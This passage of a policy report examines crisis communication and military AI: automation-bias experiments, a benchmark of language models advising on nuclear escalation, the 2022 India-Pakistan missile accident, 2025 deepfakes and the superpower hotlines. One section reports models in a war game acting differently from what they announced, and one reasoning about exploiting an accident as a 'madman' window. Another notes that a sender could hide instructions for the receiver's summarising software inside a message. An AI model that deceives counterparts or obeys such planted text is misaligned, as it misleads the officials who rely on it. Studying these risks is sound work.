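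A's satellites show the frigates leaving. A's officers know they have no plan to attack, so the departure looks unprovoked. They take reasonable precautions too, dispersing their aircraft to smaller airfields and calling an ally. B's software detects the dispersal and raises its estimate of the likelihood of an attack, and the admiral asks for more ships.

The software wrongly treats A's reaction as fresh evidence about A's plans. Suppose B put the chance of an attack at 20% after the radio traffic. In the software's historical data, states dispersed their aircraft before 80% of attacks and in 20% of the crises that passed without one. The dispersal therefore multiplies the odds by four, and the estimate rises to 50%. But once B's frigates had sailed, A would probably have dispersed its aircraft whatever its plans, perhaps 95% of the time if it was planning an attack and 90% if it was not.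 On those figures, the estimate should rise only to 21%. The software can make this correction only if it has a record of B's own ship movements, and a system built to watch A may not have one.

When the admiral counted the cost of moving the frigates, he also left out the harm A might do in response to seeing them move. If he had included it, he might have waited for a higher probability or chosen a precaution that A could not see.

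Phua offers this as an argument, and he cites no case in which such a loop led to war. He also says that the instability is old and that AI only puts new pressure on it, by shortening the time in which leaders can test an interpretation before they act. It could equally lengthen that time. If software detects A's preparations an hour earlier, B's leaders have an extra hour to think, provided that they do not use it to send ships to sea. Phua accepts that delay is sometimes too dangerous. He would have leaders ask four questions before they respond to a warning: whether the other side will see the response, whether they can reverse it, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows their later options. His commentary also separates five kinds of response, which B might compare like this:

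| B's response | Can A see it? | How easily can B reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Calling in more analysts overnight | Probably not | Easily, and at no political cost |
| Recalling crews to the frigates in port | Perhaps | Within hours |
| Sending the frigates to the reef | Yes | Quickly, though it may look like a retreat |
| Warning A in public | Yes | With difficulty, because B's own voters heard it |
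| Asking an ally to send ships | Once they sail | Only with the ally's agreement |

B can take the first two steps on weak evidence. If it also sends the frigates, it should tell A at the same time, for example by writing, "Two of our frigates are leaving port as a precaution. They will stay 20 miles from the reef." A has no reason to take B's word for this, but it can watch where the frigates go.

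### Who trusts the machine too much

Petrov doubted his system, and it matters how often other people would do the same. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when the evidence supports that advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

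The participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds for each round. In most of these rounds, they then received a suggestion and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the suggestion came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the suggestion was correct.

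Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answers to follow its suggestions. They combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. People at the bottom of the index switched after 20% of the AI's suggestions. The rate rose to 25% further up the index and fell to 16% at the top. Participants also switched more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice.

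These rates understate how often participants switched when a suggestion contradicted their first answer. If half the suggestions were correct, half contradicted that answer, however accurate the participant was. Few people would switch when the suggestion matched their answer, so a rate of 25% means that they switched in nearly half of the disagreements.

However, taking the advice was not always a mistake. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, which is little better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The switching rate measures how much people relied on the machine, not whether they relied on it too much. The top of the curve is also less certain than the rest, because three quarters of the answers came from people who scored below about 0.31 on an index where the highest score was 0.86.

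The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little for a task that junior personnel would do. That is fair for spotting aircraft but less convincing for a warning centre, where officers train for years on one system. The result may apply better to the officers' superiors. A minister who uses a chatbot at home and has had one briefing on the military's software probably falls near the middle of the index, where people deferred most.

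Participants followed a human adviser more than an AI when both were described as well tested, but they preferred the AI when both were described as still in testing. This is worrying because a government under pressure in a crisis may well switch on a system that its engineers have not finished testing.

### Language models as crisis advisers

A radar alarm gives an officer a single warning to accept or reject, while a language model can also explain what an adversary probably intends and recommend a response. Studies in 2024 found that several models escalated in simulated conflicts and were more aggressive than human experts, but those models are now old.

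*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models from American and Chinese developers. Jensen works at CSIS, and Scale AI took part. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which state the model advised and adding sentences about the danger. They gave each prompt to each model five times, with the options in a new random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

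Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation. Threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. Averaged across the models, 31% of answers chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use when the state asking was North Korea, compared with 10% when it was the United States. This gap may partly reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine, and Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias.

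The inconsistency probably matters more to someone who has to rely on such advice. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, a Chinese model, that figure was 42%. An official who asks once cannot know that the next answer might be different. Asking five times would reveal the spread, but a consistent model is not necessarily cautious. Google's Gemini was the most consistent on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

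In May 2026, before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* gave a more alarming account of this research. Drawing on a study of seven models, apparently an earlier version of the benchmark, it reported that DeepSeek had recommended nuclear use more than 10% of the time and presented escalation as a particular problem of Chinese models. The August paper contradicts both claims. No model chose nuclear options more than 2% of the time, and ERNIE, which is also Chinese, chose them least often. The August paper is the better guide because it sets out its methods in full.

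### Whether the models meant what they signalled

In the benchmark, each model answered a single question and faced no opponent. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play against each other as the leaders of two nuclear powers. He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and announced its intended action. It then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement, from a list of 30 that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

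In the simulated crises, the models' actions matched their announcements about 70% of the time. The rate was 72% to 75% for GPT-5.2 and Claude, and half for Gemini. Claude's reliability varied with the stakes. When they were low, it did what it had announced 84% of the time. In the middle of the escalation scale, which includes the first use of tactical nuclear weapons, it went further than it had announced in 70% of cases. Its opponents could see this record but did not adjust. A government that uses a rival's conduct in minor incidents to judge whether to trust its word could make the same mistake.

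Payne also built accidents into the game. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more severe one. The model learned that this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the resulting action. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. In the reasoning that Payne quotes, the models often looked for ways to benefit from the misunderstanding. After one accident, GPT-5.2 noted that its opponent might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and called this a "madman" window. An adviser that reasons this way might recommend leaving an accident unexplained, even though it is in A's interest to explain the one at the reef immediately.

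Deadlines also affected play. GPT-5.2 lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, mostly by holding back, but won 75% of the games with one. Its median peak escalation per game rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. The deadlines in Payne's game were much harsher than a request for a reply by noon, because the side that was losing when time ran out lost for good. A government would still be sensible to explain what happens when its deadline passes, in case the reader assumes the worst or uses software that predicts it.

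### From simulated crises to real staffs

Some of these results probably reflect the rules of the games more than the models. Under Payne's rules, the side that escalates further gains territory, and a side that gains enough territory wins. None of his models ever made a concession, but a player trying to win under these rules has little reason to make one. The rules also kept each side from seeing the other's announcement until the following turn, so an announcement could build or damage a reputation but could not calm the opponent before the next move, as a crisis message is meant to do.

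The benchmark has a similar gap. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that its options do not include signalling privately or asking for more information, so a model could not advise B to telephone A and ask about the radio traffic. They also have no human answers for comparison. Five experienced diplomats might disagree about the same scenario as much as the five runs did, although one diplomat asked five times would probably give more consistent answers.

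Real staffs would also put people between the model and the decision. CSIS notes that the United States and China both said in 2024 that humans would keep authority over nuclear launches. That promise covers the final decision, but not who or what prepares the assessment behind it. If a model has described an adversary's radio traffic as preparation for an attack, the person with authority starts from that description.

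Experience may not correct bad AI advice on going to war. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) explain why in *Integrators at War* by comparing such advice with codes and ciphers. When a cipher fails, the enemy reads the messages and acts on them, so the failure can come to light. If a government attacks first because software classified troop movements as preparation for an attack, nobody can find out whether the other side would have attacked. The staff may even count the episode as a success and trust the software more, without any evidence that the trust is justified.

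The exact percentages are therefore not a reliable guide to a real crisis, especially since the developers have released newer models and a military would add its own instructions and documents. The variation between runs is more likely to carry over, because it appeared in all eight models and earlier studies found it with different questions. The sensitivity to wording is also more likely to carry over. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased DeepSeek's rate of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points and GPT's by 4.2. An anxious official may include such a sentence in a question without thinking about it.

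### Messages that software may read first

If software already sorts intelligence for B's leaders, it may also sort A's messages. A foreign ministry that receives hundreds of documents an hour during a crisis has good reason to use a model to translate them, summarise them and rank them by urgency or threat. It is unclear whether any government does this with crisis notifications, but a sender cannot rule it out, and the receiving government would usually not tell them.

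A summary can easily remove the most important part of a message. Suppose A writes, "Our operations centre gave no order to fire. We are still asking our other commands." A model might shorten this to "A denies ordering the attack". This turns a limited statement into a complete denial and changes "fire" to "attack". If A later finds that a local commander did give the order, B will believe that A lied. A can make the limit harder to drop by putting it in the same sentence as the claim: "We have checked only our operations centre, and it gave no order to fire."

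Software that scores messages for hostility may also rate stock diplomatic phrases as threats. One example is "we reserve the right to take all necessary measures", which diplomats know often means that a government has decided nothing yet. A notification about an accident is better without such phrases, and a government that feels it must use one can put it in a separate statement.

A should also assume that B's software will compare A's promises with what A's forces then do. If A writes that its boats will be in port by 12:00 and the last one arrives at 15:00, the software may record a broken promise, even if a person might overlook the delay. A is more likely to keep a less impressive promise, such as "We have ordered all boats back to port, and the slowest should arrive by about 15:00."

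Before sending a message, A can ask several models, several times each, to summarize the draft in two lines. If some of the summaries get the facts wrong, the wording needs work. A doesn't know which system B uses, so accurate summaries are only weak evidence that B's system will read the message correctly. The test takes a few minutes, which A may not have in the first hour after an incident, so it may prefer to test its standard wording in peacetime.

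A should limit how far it tailors its messages to B's software. A state planning an attack can also polish its message until software rates it as harmless, and could even hide instructions to the software in the text. If B found such instructions in a message from A, it would have good reason to distrust everything else A had sent. B can protect itself by showing its officials the original message beside the summary and by not letting the software's score change the readiness of its forces.

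The simplest safeguard is to ask for a reply from a person. A can end its message by writing, "Please have your duty officer telephone ours and read back the position of the boat and the distance we ask your ships to keep." If nobody calls within ten minutes, A knows that the message may still be in a queue, a warning Norway did not have about its letter.

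## India and Pakistan: a stray missile in 2022 and forged videos in 2025

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. Although the two armies had a direct telephone line, India took two days to explain the accident publicly, and its explanation was vague. AI played no part in that accident. In May 2025, when the two nuclear-armed countries were fighting, somebody used AI to forge a video in which Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to admit losses.

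### From launch to explanation

The missile was a BrahMos, a supersonic weapon that India developed with Russia. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* reconstructs its flight from official statements and photographs of the debris. At 18:43 Pakistani time, Pakistan's air force detected a fast object 104 km inside India, near the town of Sirsa. It turned north-west, crossed the border three minutes later and crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 18:50. It damaged some property but hurt nobody.

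Indian officials later said the missile had come from near Ambala, about 175 km from Sirsa. The Federation of American Scientists finds this more likely, because there is a known BrahMos base near Ambala and none near Sirsa. If so, at the reported speed, the missile would have been in the air for about three minutes before Pakistan's radars detected it. Pakistani officers may therefore have been judging its purpose from only part of its path.

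A telephone call from India could hardly have reached Pakistan before the missile crashed. Kapil Kak, a retired Indian air vice marshal, estimated that India's air force chief would have heard about the launch within five minutes, and someone would then have had to place the call. But a call would have been useful in the hours after the crash. Having heard nothing from India, Pakistan stopped all military and civilian flights for nearly six hours and reportedly put front-line bases and strike aircraft on high alert.

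According to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022), Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because its first assessment suggested that something was amiss. Neither country's military answered Bloomberg's questions, so this account remains unconfirmed. The same report says that Indian air force officials shut down their missile systems to prevent another launch. This was comparable to grounding the patrol boats at the reef, but Pakistan could not see the shutdown and apparently was not told about it.

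On the evening of 10 March, Pakistan's military spokesman, Major General Babar Iftikhar, told reporters that a "high-speed flying object" had come from India. The Pakistani side described it as a supersonic missile that was certainly unarmed. Iftikhar did not accuse India of an attack, and left it to India to explain what had happened. His statement was arguably the most useful message of the episode, because it gave India a chance to admit an accident before Pakistan committed itself to another explanation.

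India's defence ministry responded on 11 March, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). It said that "a technical malfunction led to the accidental firing of a missile" during routine maintenance, called the incident "deeply regrettable" and announced an inquiry. The next day Pakistan summoned India's senior diplomat in Islamabad and rejected this "simplistic explanation". In its Press Information Department's *Indian Official Acceptance of Accidental Firing of Missile* (2022), Pakistan asked what kind of missile it was, why it had turned, whether it could destroy itself in flight and why India had not called at once. It also asked whether India's armed forces or "some rogue elements" had been handling the missile, and demanded a joint inquiry.

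The Pakistani bases reportedly stayed on alert until 13:00 on 14 March, more than two days after India's explanation. India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, spoke to parliament on 15 March. Rediff (2022) reported that he called the launch regrettable and announced a review of procedures for operating and maintaining the missiles.

### What India's 75 words left out

India's first statement ran to 75 words, according to The Wire, an Indian news site. It didn't name the missile, the launch site or the armed service responsible. One sentence read, "It is learnt that the missile landed in an area of Pakistan." In APLN's *An Accidental Missile Launch and a Lesson for Indian Communications*, Ruhee Neog, an Indian security scholar, points out that this sentence hides who learned this and suggests that the missile acted by itself. India may have meant to sound calm, but readers took the wording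 as a sign that the government did not think the matter was serious.

In its statement, India reported the event and denied any intent. It did not say whether another missile might follow, although by then it apparently had a reassuring answer. It also asked nothing of Pakistan and did not say when it would report further.

India's initial account of the cause did not last, because Indian officials started to blame human error once the inquiry began. Janes (2022) reported that on 23 August 2022 the government dismissed three air force officers whom it held primarily responsible, after the inquiry found that they had departed from standard procedures. India could have avoided this reversal by denying intent and leaving the cause open, as A should at the reef.

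The new explanation also suited India commercially. India had agreed in January to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million, and customers worry less about careless officers than about a faulty missile. The finding could still be true. India's original claim of a malfunction went against the same commercial interest, so India does not seem to have been protecting its exports from the start. But India kept the inquiry internal, and Pakistan could not check the result.

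Many Pakistani experts did not believe the launch was an accident. CISS, a research centre in Islamabad, found that a larger share of the strategists whose views it gathered thought it was a deliberate test of Pakistan's reactions. In September 2022, after the dismissals, the former head of Pakistan's nuclear planning staff, Khalid Kidwai, said that "the launch was no accident", according to The Express Tribune's *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*. He argued that nobody could launch a nuclear-capable missile without political clearance and days or weeks of planning.

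Kidwai's argument depends on how India controls the BrahMos. Shukla (2022), in *BrahMos can't be mistaken for nuclear-tipped missile*, says the rule requiring two people to launch a nuclear ballistic missile does not apply to this one. But Indian defence sources also said a launch required bypassing mechanical and software locks and entering codes, so it is hard to imagine that a single slip caused it. Several lapses during an inspection are still more plausible than a deliberate test of Pakistan's defences, since India had to disown the missile, which hurt its reputation and perhaps its exports. The United States also said it saw no sign of anything other than an accident, according to The Quint.

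### The telephone that nobody picked up

The hotline links India's and Pakistan's directors general of military operations, the senior officers who run each army's operations. Sethi (2024) traces its history in *Resilient Nuclear Crisis Communications*. It has existed for more than 50 years, and the two sides usually exchange notes on it every Tuesday, mostly about activity on the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. They used it when an Indian army helicopter strayed into Pakistani territory in bad weather in October 2011. In February 2021 they used it to renew a ceasefire and promised to use it again to "resolve any unforeseen situation or misunderstanding".

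The BrahMos flew 13 months later, on a Wednesday. Pakistani officials said that India did not call. Some Indian reports, citing unnamed sources, claimed that India had informed "relevant Pakistani authorities", but The Wire notes that the reports did not specify who was told or when. Pakistan's national security adviser, Moeed Yusuf, denied the claim and said that India took two and a half days to explain itself, The EurAsian Times reported. His version is more convincing, because India had strong reason to publish the time of a call if it had made one.

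Sethi points out that either side could have used the line, India to give information and Pakistan to ask for it. As far as outsiders know, the line was working, and both governments had recently promised to use it.

Neog suggests that India may have wanted to understand the accident before committing to a public position. That would explain a cautious press release better than it explains why India said nothing over a private line. India was quicker in 2016, when its troops raided targets across the Line of Control and its director general of military operations told both his Pakistani counterpart and the press in less than a day. Officials had planned what to say about the raid along with the operation itself. In 2022 they apparently had nothing prepared, which is a reason to draft messages about accidents in advance.

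### Four agreements and a gap

India and Pakistan had signed several agreements on notifying each other of dangerous events. The table compares the four that came closest to covering the launch.

| Agreement | What it asks for | Why it did not clearly apply |
|---|---|---|
| Airspace violations, 1991 | A prompt investigation of any inadvertent violation, with the results sent "without delay" | The two governments wrote it for aircraft |
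| Lahore memorandum, 1999 | Immediate notice of accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incidents that carry a nuclear risk | India regards the BrahMos as a conventional weapon |
| Ballistic missile tests, 2005 | At least three days' notice before the launch window of a planned test | The BrahMos is a cruise missile, and nobody had planned a test |
| Nuclear weapon accidents, 2007 | An immediate exchange of information about accidents with nuclear arms | The missile carried no nuclear warhead |

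Commentators mention the 2005 agreement most often. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, *Agreement on Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles*, covers only ballistic missiles, which burn their fuel in the first minutes and then fall along a predictable path. It does not cover cruise missiles, which have power throughout their flight and can turn. The Arms Control Association's *India, Pakistan Sign Missile Notification Pact* noted this exclusion when the two countries signed. The agreement includes a short form with blanks for the test dates, which one side sends through its foreign office. *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022) contrasts India's two-day delay with the agreement's 72 hours of notice. The comparison is misleading because a government cannot give three days' notice of an accident, whatever the type of missile.

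The *Agreement Between India and Pakistan on Prevention of Air Space Violations* (1991) fits better. Under it, each side is to raise urgent air matters over the telephone line between the two army headquarters. Its detailed rules concern aircraft, but officials could have used it as a reason to call.

The 1999 memorandum, whose text the Acronym Institute reproduces, is harder to dismiss than the table suggests because, like the American-Soviet agreement of 1971, it covers unexplained incidents. India knew that it had fired an unarmed conventional missile, but for the first minutes Pakistan knew only that a fast object was approaching. The risk of a nuclear response therefore depended on what Pakistan feared the missile was carrying. India's government later told a court that the launch could have led to a warlike situation, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan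 Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. That statement makes it harder to argue that India had no duty to notify Pakistan.

India and Pakistan have not added cruise missiles to their 2005 agreement, which covers only ballistic missiles. The Stimson Center (2024), a Washington think tank, explains that India in particular saw little to gain. A new agreement would have looked like a concession to Pakistan's criticism at a time when India wanted as little contact with Pakistan as possible. Listing the BrahMos beside ballistic missiles would also have weakened India's claim that the BrahMos is not a nuclear weapon. India preferred to dismiss officers and revise its own procedures, which required nothing from Pakistan.

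### Why writers on military AI cite the launch

Wallin and Reddie (2023), in *Time to Act*, open their case for international AI safety standards with the BrahMos incident, alongside Petrov's false alarm of 1983 and a missile that exploded in the Polish village of Przewodów in 2022, raising fears that NATO might be drawn into the war in Ukraine. None of the three incidents involved AI. Wallin and Reddie argue that such close calls might become more common as militaries bring AI into targeting, early warning and decision support. They also want governments to have a way to tell each other quickly that a system has malfunctioned.

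The missile resembled the patrol boat in several respects. Once launched, it had no crew to call and apparently no means of destroying itself. Its path reflected data that people had entered earlier. Some Indian defence sources said that it followed a route loaded for wartime, but that "certain factors" kept it away from any real target. Pakistan therefore could not infer from the missile's path what India intended that evening.

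The cause of the 2022 launch was probably easier to find than it would have been with an autonomous system. India could question the officers and check their actions against written procedures. If a machine-learning model had launched the missile, India might have had a complete log and still not known why it happened.

### Restraint before any explanation

Pakistan held back in 2022 before India had said anything, so India's communication does not explain that restraint. If Bloomberg's account is right, Pakistani officers decided against retaliating because of what they had seen themselves. Pakistan had also said publicly that the missile was unarmed before India published its statement.

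The Stimson Center attributes the calm outcome to several factors. Pakistan was convinced that the missile carried no warhead, the 2021 ceasefire was holding, and both countries were mainly concerned with other borders, Pakistan with its Afghan one and India with its Chinese one. The center also credits India's expressions of regret, though these can have helped only in the days that followed. Another article on the center's South Asian Voices site stresses luck and the limited damage.

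Shukla adds that Pakistan's air defences would almost certainly have recognised a BrahMos. This point is less persuasive, because Pakistani officers were still calling the weapon "an unknown missile" a day later. They also could not have confirmed that the missile was unarmed until it came down. While it was in the air, they held back because they were following peacetime rules. Pakistani officials said they had not tried to shoot it down because the measures for war or escalation are different.

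The rival explanation is therefore largely right about the first night, but it is also a reason to worry about the next accident, because most of those conditions disappear in a crisis. In February 2019, after a suicide bomber had killed 40 Indian paramilitary police, India bombed a target inside Pakistan and the two air forces fought. Pakistan called a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons and made sure that India knew. If a missile had strayed into Pakistan that week, officers there would have been following wartime rules and expecting an attack, and the missile might have killed someone. A call from India within minutes might not have been enough, but without one Pakistan would have had much less reason to assume an accident.

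### Forged admissions in 2025

The fighting of May 2025 followed an attack by gunmen on Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. After the attack, India suspended a treaty on shared rivers, and Pakistan threatened to respond with force "across the complete spectrum of national power". The Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* describes this as a thinly veiled nuclear threat. On 6 May, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir in what it called Operation Sindoor.

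Two days later, a video spread in which Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, Pakistan's military spokesman, appeared to tell the press, "We regret to confirm that two JF-17 aircraft were lost during active duty," and to add in Urdu that the loss was an emotional blow. Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani service, received the clip on WhatsApp and transcribed it. Chatterjee (2025), in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, found that the voice was AI-generated and that the lips did not match the words. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, traced the footage to a real briefing of 27 December 2024 that was still on the Pakistani military's YouTube channel.

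Alt News found that the forgery had spread beyond social media to news outlets, which published the supposed admission and then deleted their reports. This matters more than the clip's view count, because an official abroad may see a news report without seeing the clip behind it, and may not notice if the report is later deleted.

Journalists on both sides of the border debunked the video quickly. The Express Tribune's *FACT CHECK* (2025) appeared in Pakistan the day the clip began to circulate, and Chatterjee's article appeared in India at lunchtime the next day. NewsMeter's *Fact Check* ran the sound through seven detection programs, and five rated it very probably synthetic. A duty officer with only one such program might have had one of the other two. The original footage was stronger evidence, but a person had to search for it. NewsMeter also looked for an Indian government or army statement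 backing the claim and found none.

Forgers targeted Indian officers too. In July 2025 a clip showed General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff, admitting the loss of seven jets. Chowdhury (2025), in *Video Of CDS Gen Anil Chauhan*, found that someone had inserted an AI-generated passage into a speech Chauhan had recently given in New Delhi. This time the Indian government's own fact-checking unit published a correction, calling the clip a deepfake and saying that the general had made no such statement (LatestLY, 2025). In another altered video, India's army chief appeared to concede the loss of six jets and 250 soldiers. Dawn counted 140,700 views of the video and found that a former provincial minister in Pakistan had shared it.

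All three officers appeared to be admitting something that hurt their own side. People tend to believe such admissions because an official has little reason to invent them. The forger exploits that belief and damages someone else's reputation. These forgeries complicate crisis communication because a true message about an accident is also an embarrassing admission. After a run of forgeries, if a real general announces that his country has fired a missile by mistake, much of his audience may think the video is fake.

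A false admission of lost aircraft is also fairly mild. It may damage morale or create pressure for revenge, but it would not lead the other side to expect an attack. A fake that reached a decision-maker directly could do more harm, and it would not need AI. After the 2008 terrorist attacks in Mumbai, a hoax caller posing as an Indian leader telephoned Pakistan's leadership. Sethi cites the view that the situation risked getting out of control because the two countries had no predictable procedures for such calls. Secure hotlines use technical means to verify who is on the line.

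### The call that stopped the fighting

The hotline that nobody used in 2022 helped to end the fighting on 10 May 2025, when the two countries' directors general of military operations spoke and agreed to stop firing. India's government later described this contact as "initiated by the Pakistani side", as quoted by LatestLY. The matter was narrow but urgent, and the two officers had enough authority over the forces involved to set a time and pass the order down.

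The hotline does not deserve all the credit. Chatham House, a London think tank, says that such channels work largely when both sides want a resolution, and that the United States has often acted as a go-between for India and Pakistan. The officers may have been carrying out a decision that their governments had reached partly by other means. Sethi describes something similar in 1999, when the two countries fought at Kargil in Kashmir. The hotline helped coordinate Pakistan's withdrawal after political leaders had decided on it. Earlier calls had also been useful, because General Malik, then India's army chief, thought they showed Pakistan moving from "feigned ignorance" to a wish to calm things down.

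Pakistan waited two days for India to explain the missile in 2022, whereas fact-checkers exposed the forged video of a spokesman in about a day in 2025. If the missile had been launched in 2025, someone could have used those two days to release a convincing fake video of an Indian general announcing a strike or apologising for a deliberate one. India would then have had to deny the video before it had explained the launch to Pakistan.

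A prompt call would have helped with both problems. Pakistani officers who have heard from their Indian counterparts can compare any video with what they were told. If they have heard nothing, they can still call the office they exchange notes with every Tuesday and ask whether the general in the video really said it.

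## Hotlines between Washington, Moscow and Beijing

The hotline between Washington and Moscow has operated since 30 August 1963 and was the model for most later ones, including those in South Asia. The United States and China have set up several links, but Chinese officials have repeatedly left American calls unanswered. This record shows what makes people use a line or ignore it, although AI played no part in any of the incidents.

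### Why the Moscow link carries text

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes waited many hours for each other's messages. At one point, according to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020), Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess which one reflected Moscow's intentions. The United States proposed a direct link two months later.

The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) made each government responsible for keeping the link working on its own territory and for delivering messages promptly to its head of government. Washington writes in English and Moscow in Russian, so the receiving side translates. The two governments swapped teleprinters so that each could print the other's alphabet. Each side made the encryption keys for its own messages and gave copies to the other's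 embassy in its own capital. Neither had to reveal how it protected the rest of its communications.

The red telephone linking Washington and Moscow is a Hollywood invention. Both governments rejected a voice line because a leader's tone is easy to misread and translating live conversation is prone to error. The Los Angeles Times (1985) gave the example of a man whose heartburn makes him sound warlike.

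In an interview in Richardson's *The Hotline* (2009), Craig Bell, who ran the American end from 2004 to 2008, gave more reasons to prefer written messages to speech. He estimated that interpreters convey 80% to 85% of what a speaker says, and the speaker cannot choose which part is lost. An interpreter could drop A's admission that it is still asking its other commands, just as a careless summary could. With a written message, the duty translator sends a first draft to the president at once, and colleagues can then check it against the original. Writing also gives an angry leader time to calm down.

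When Russia and Georgia went to war in August 2008, Admiral Mullen, the top American officer, wanted to speak to his Russian counterpart immediately. He used a separate voice line between the two defence ministries, which had no interpreters on standby because calls were normally scheduled in advance. Bell, a translator with little experience of interpreting, stepped in. He corrected the Russian interpreter a couple of times to prevent misunderstandings, and afterwards he had to listen to the tape because he could not remember the conversation as a whole.

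Historians cited in *Close Calls* (Taylor and Bean, 2022) find text too slow for some situations and, in others, so fast that leaders have no time to consult their allies.

### How the link stays ready

A translator and a communications operator staff the American end around the clock in eight-hour shifts, and the two sides test the link every hour. Glenn Nordin, a translator in the 1960s, sent passages from a geography schoolbook to test the machines without offending anyone. He told Vergun (2013), in *Hotline, now 50 years old, continues to promote dialog with Russians*, that a Finnish farmer once cut the cable with his plough. A radio route through North Africa served as the backup.

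The tests exercise the people as well as the equipment. When a new test message arrives, the translator on duty translates it, the next shift's translator reviews the result, and the chief certifies it. Bell said this took less than a quarter of a typical shift and that translators spent most of the rest practising their Russian.

The equipment has changed several times. Satellite circuits came into service in 1978, and fax machines, which let leaders send maps and charts, were added in 1986, according to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984). Since January 2008 the link has carried email over dedicated satellite and cable circuits, with a separate chat program for operators to coordinate their work. A navy could use such a system to send a chart of an area it wants the other side's ships to avoid.

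### What leaders have used it for

In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Washington and Moscow exchanged twenty messages over the link. One of them is a useful precedent for reporting an incident. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, by mistake according to the Israeli and American governments, and American aircraft took off from a carrier to investigate. President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, about the attack and the flight before anyone in Moscow could mistake the aircraft for an American entry into the war. He said the aircraft were only going to investigate and asked Kosygin to inform the other parties.

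Two days later the link made matters worse. Kosygin complained that Johnson's information about an Israeli ceasefire in Syria was "not borne out" by events. He then threatened military action if the fighting did not stop within hours, and Johnson moved the American fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The crisis eased partly because Israel had by then taken the ground it wanted.

Johnson's message about the aircraft concerned forces under his command, but his assurances about the fighting in Syria depended on what Israel did. A's assurances about the reef would likewise depend on what an ally did if that ally's ships were nearby.

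Later presidents also used the link to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger wrote that, as Nixon's national security adviser, he helped draft a hotline message during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan to "keep up the pressure" on Moscow. Jimmy Carter said he sent his toughest message as president over the hotline after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Miller concludes that the hotline can carry a threat or a lie as easily as a reassurance.

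In some crises, the hotline between Washington and Moscow went unused or a call between leaders failed. Soviet officers did not use the hotline to check the false missile warning of September 1983. On 11 September 2001, President Putin was worried about the higher alert level of American forces and tried to reach President Bush, but the White House could not connect them. *To the Point of Failure* (Walker and Wehsener, 2022) classifies this as an accidental failure, in which the caller does everything right but the other leader is out of reach.

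### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

Presidents rarely need the hotline, but officials in Washington and Moscow have exchanged factual notices every day for decades. In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened the following year, one in the State Department and the other in what is now Russia's defence ministry. By 2012 the American centre was exchanging notices with more than 55 governments, according to the U.S. State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). Its watch officers work around the clock and handle six languages.

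Most of the traffic consists of notifications that treaties require, and the agreements specify what each one must contain. A notice of a ballistic missile launch, for example, gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile should come down. The watch officer checks that the information is complete, translates it and passes it to the right office, without having to choose a tone or interpret the other side's motives.

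The centres can also handle events that no treaty covers. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, write that the two sides sometimes send ad hoc messages, and that a person at each end tests the line every two hours. They believe the centres have proved valuable, but admit that the centres' contribution to preventing war is hard to measure. Gottemoeller is not a neutral judge, since she negotiated the New START arms treaty, which generated much of the centres' traffic.

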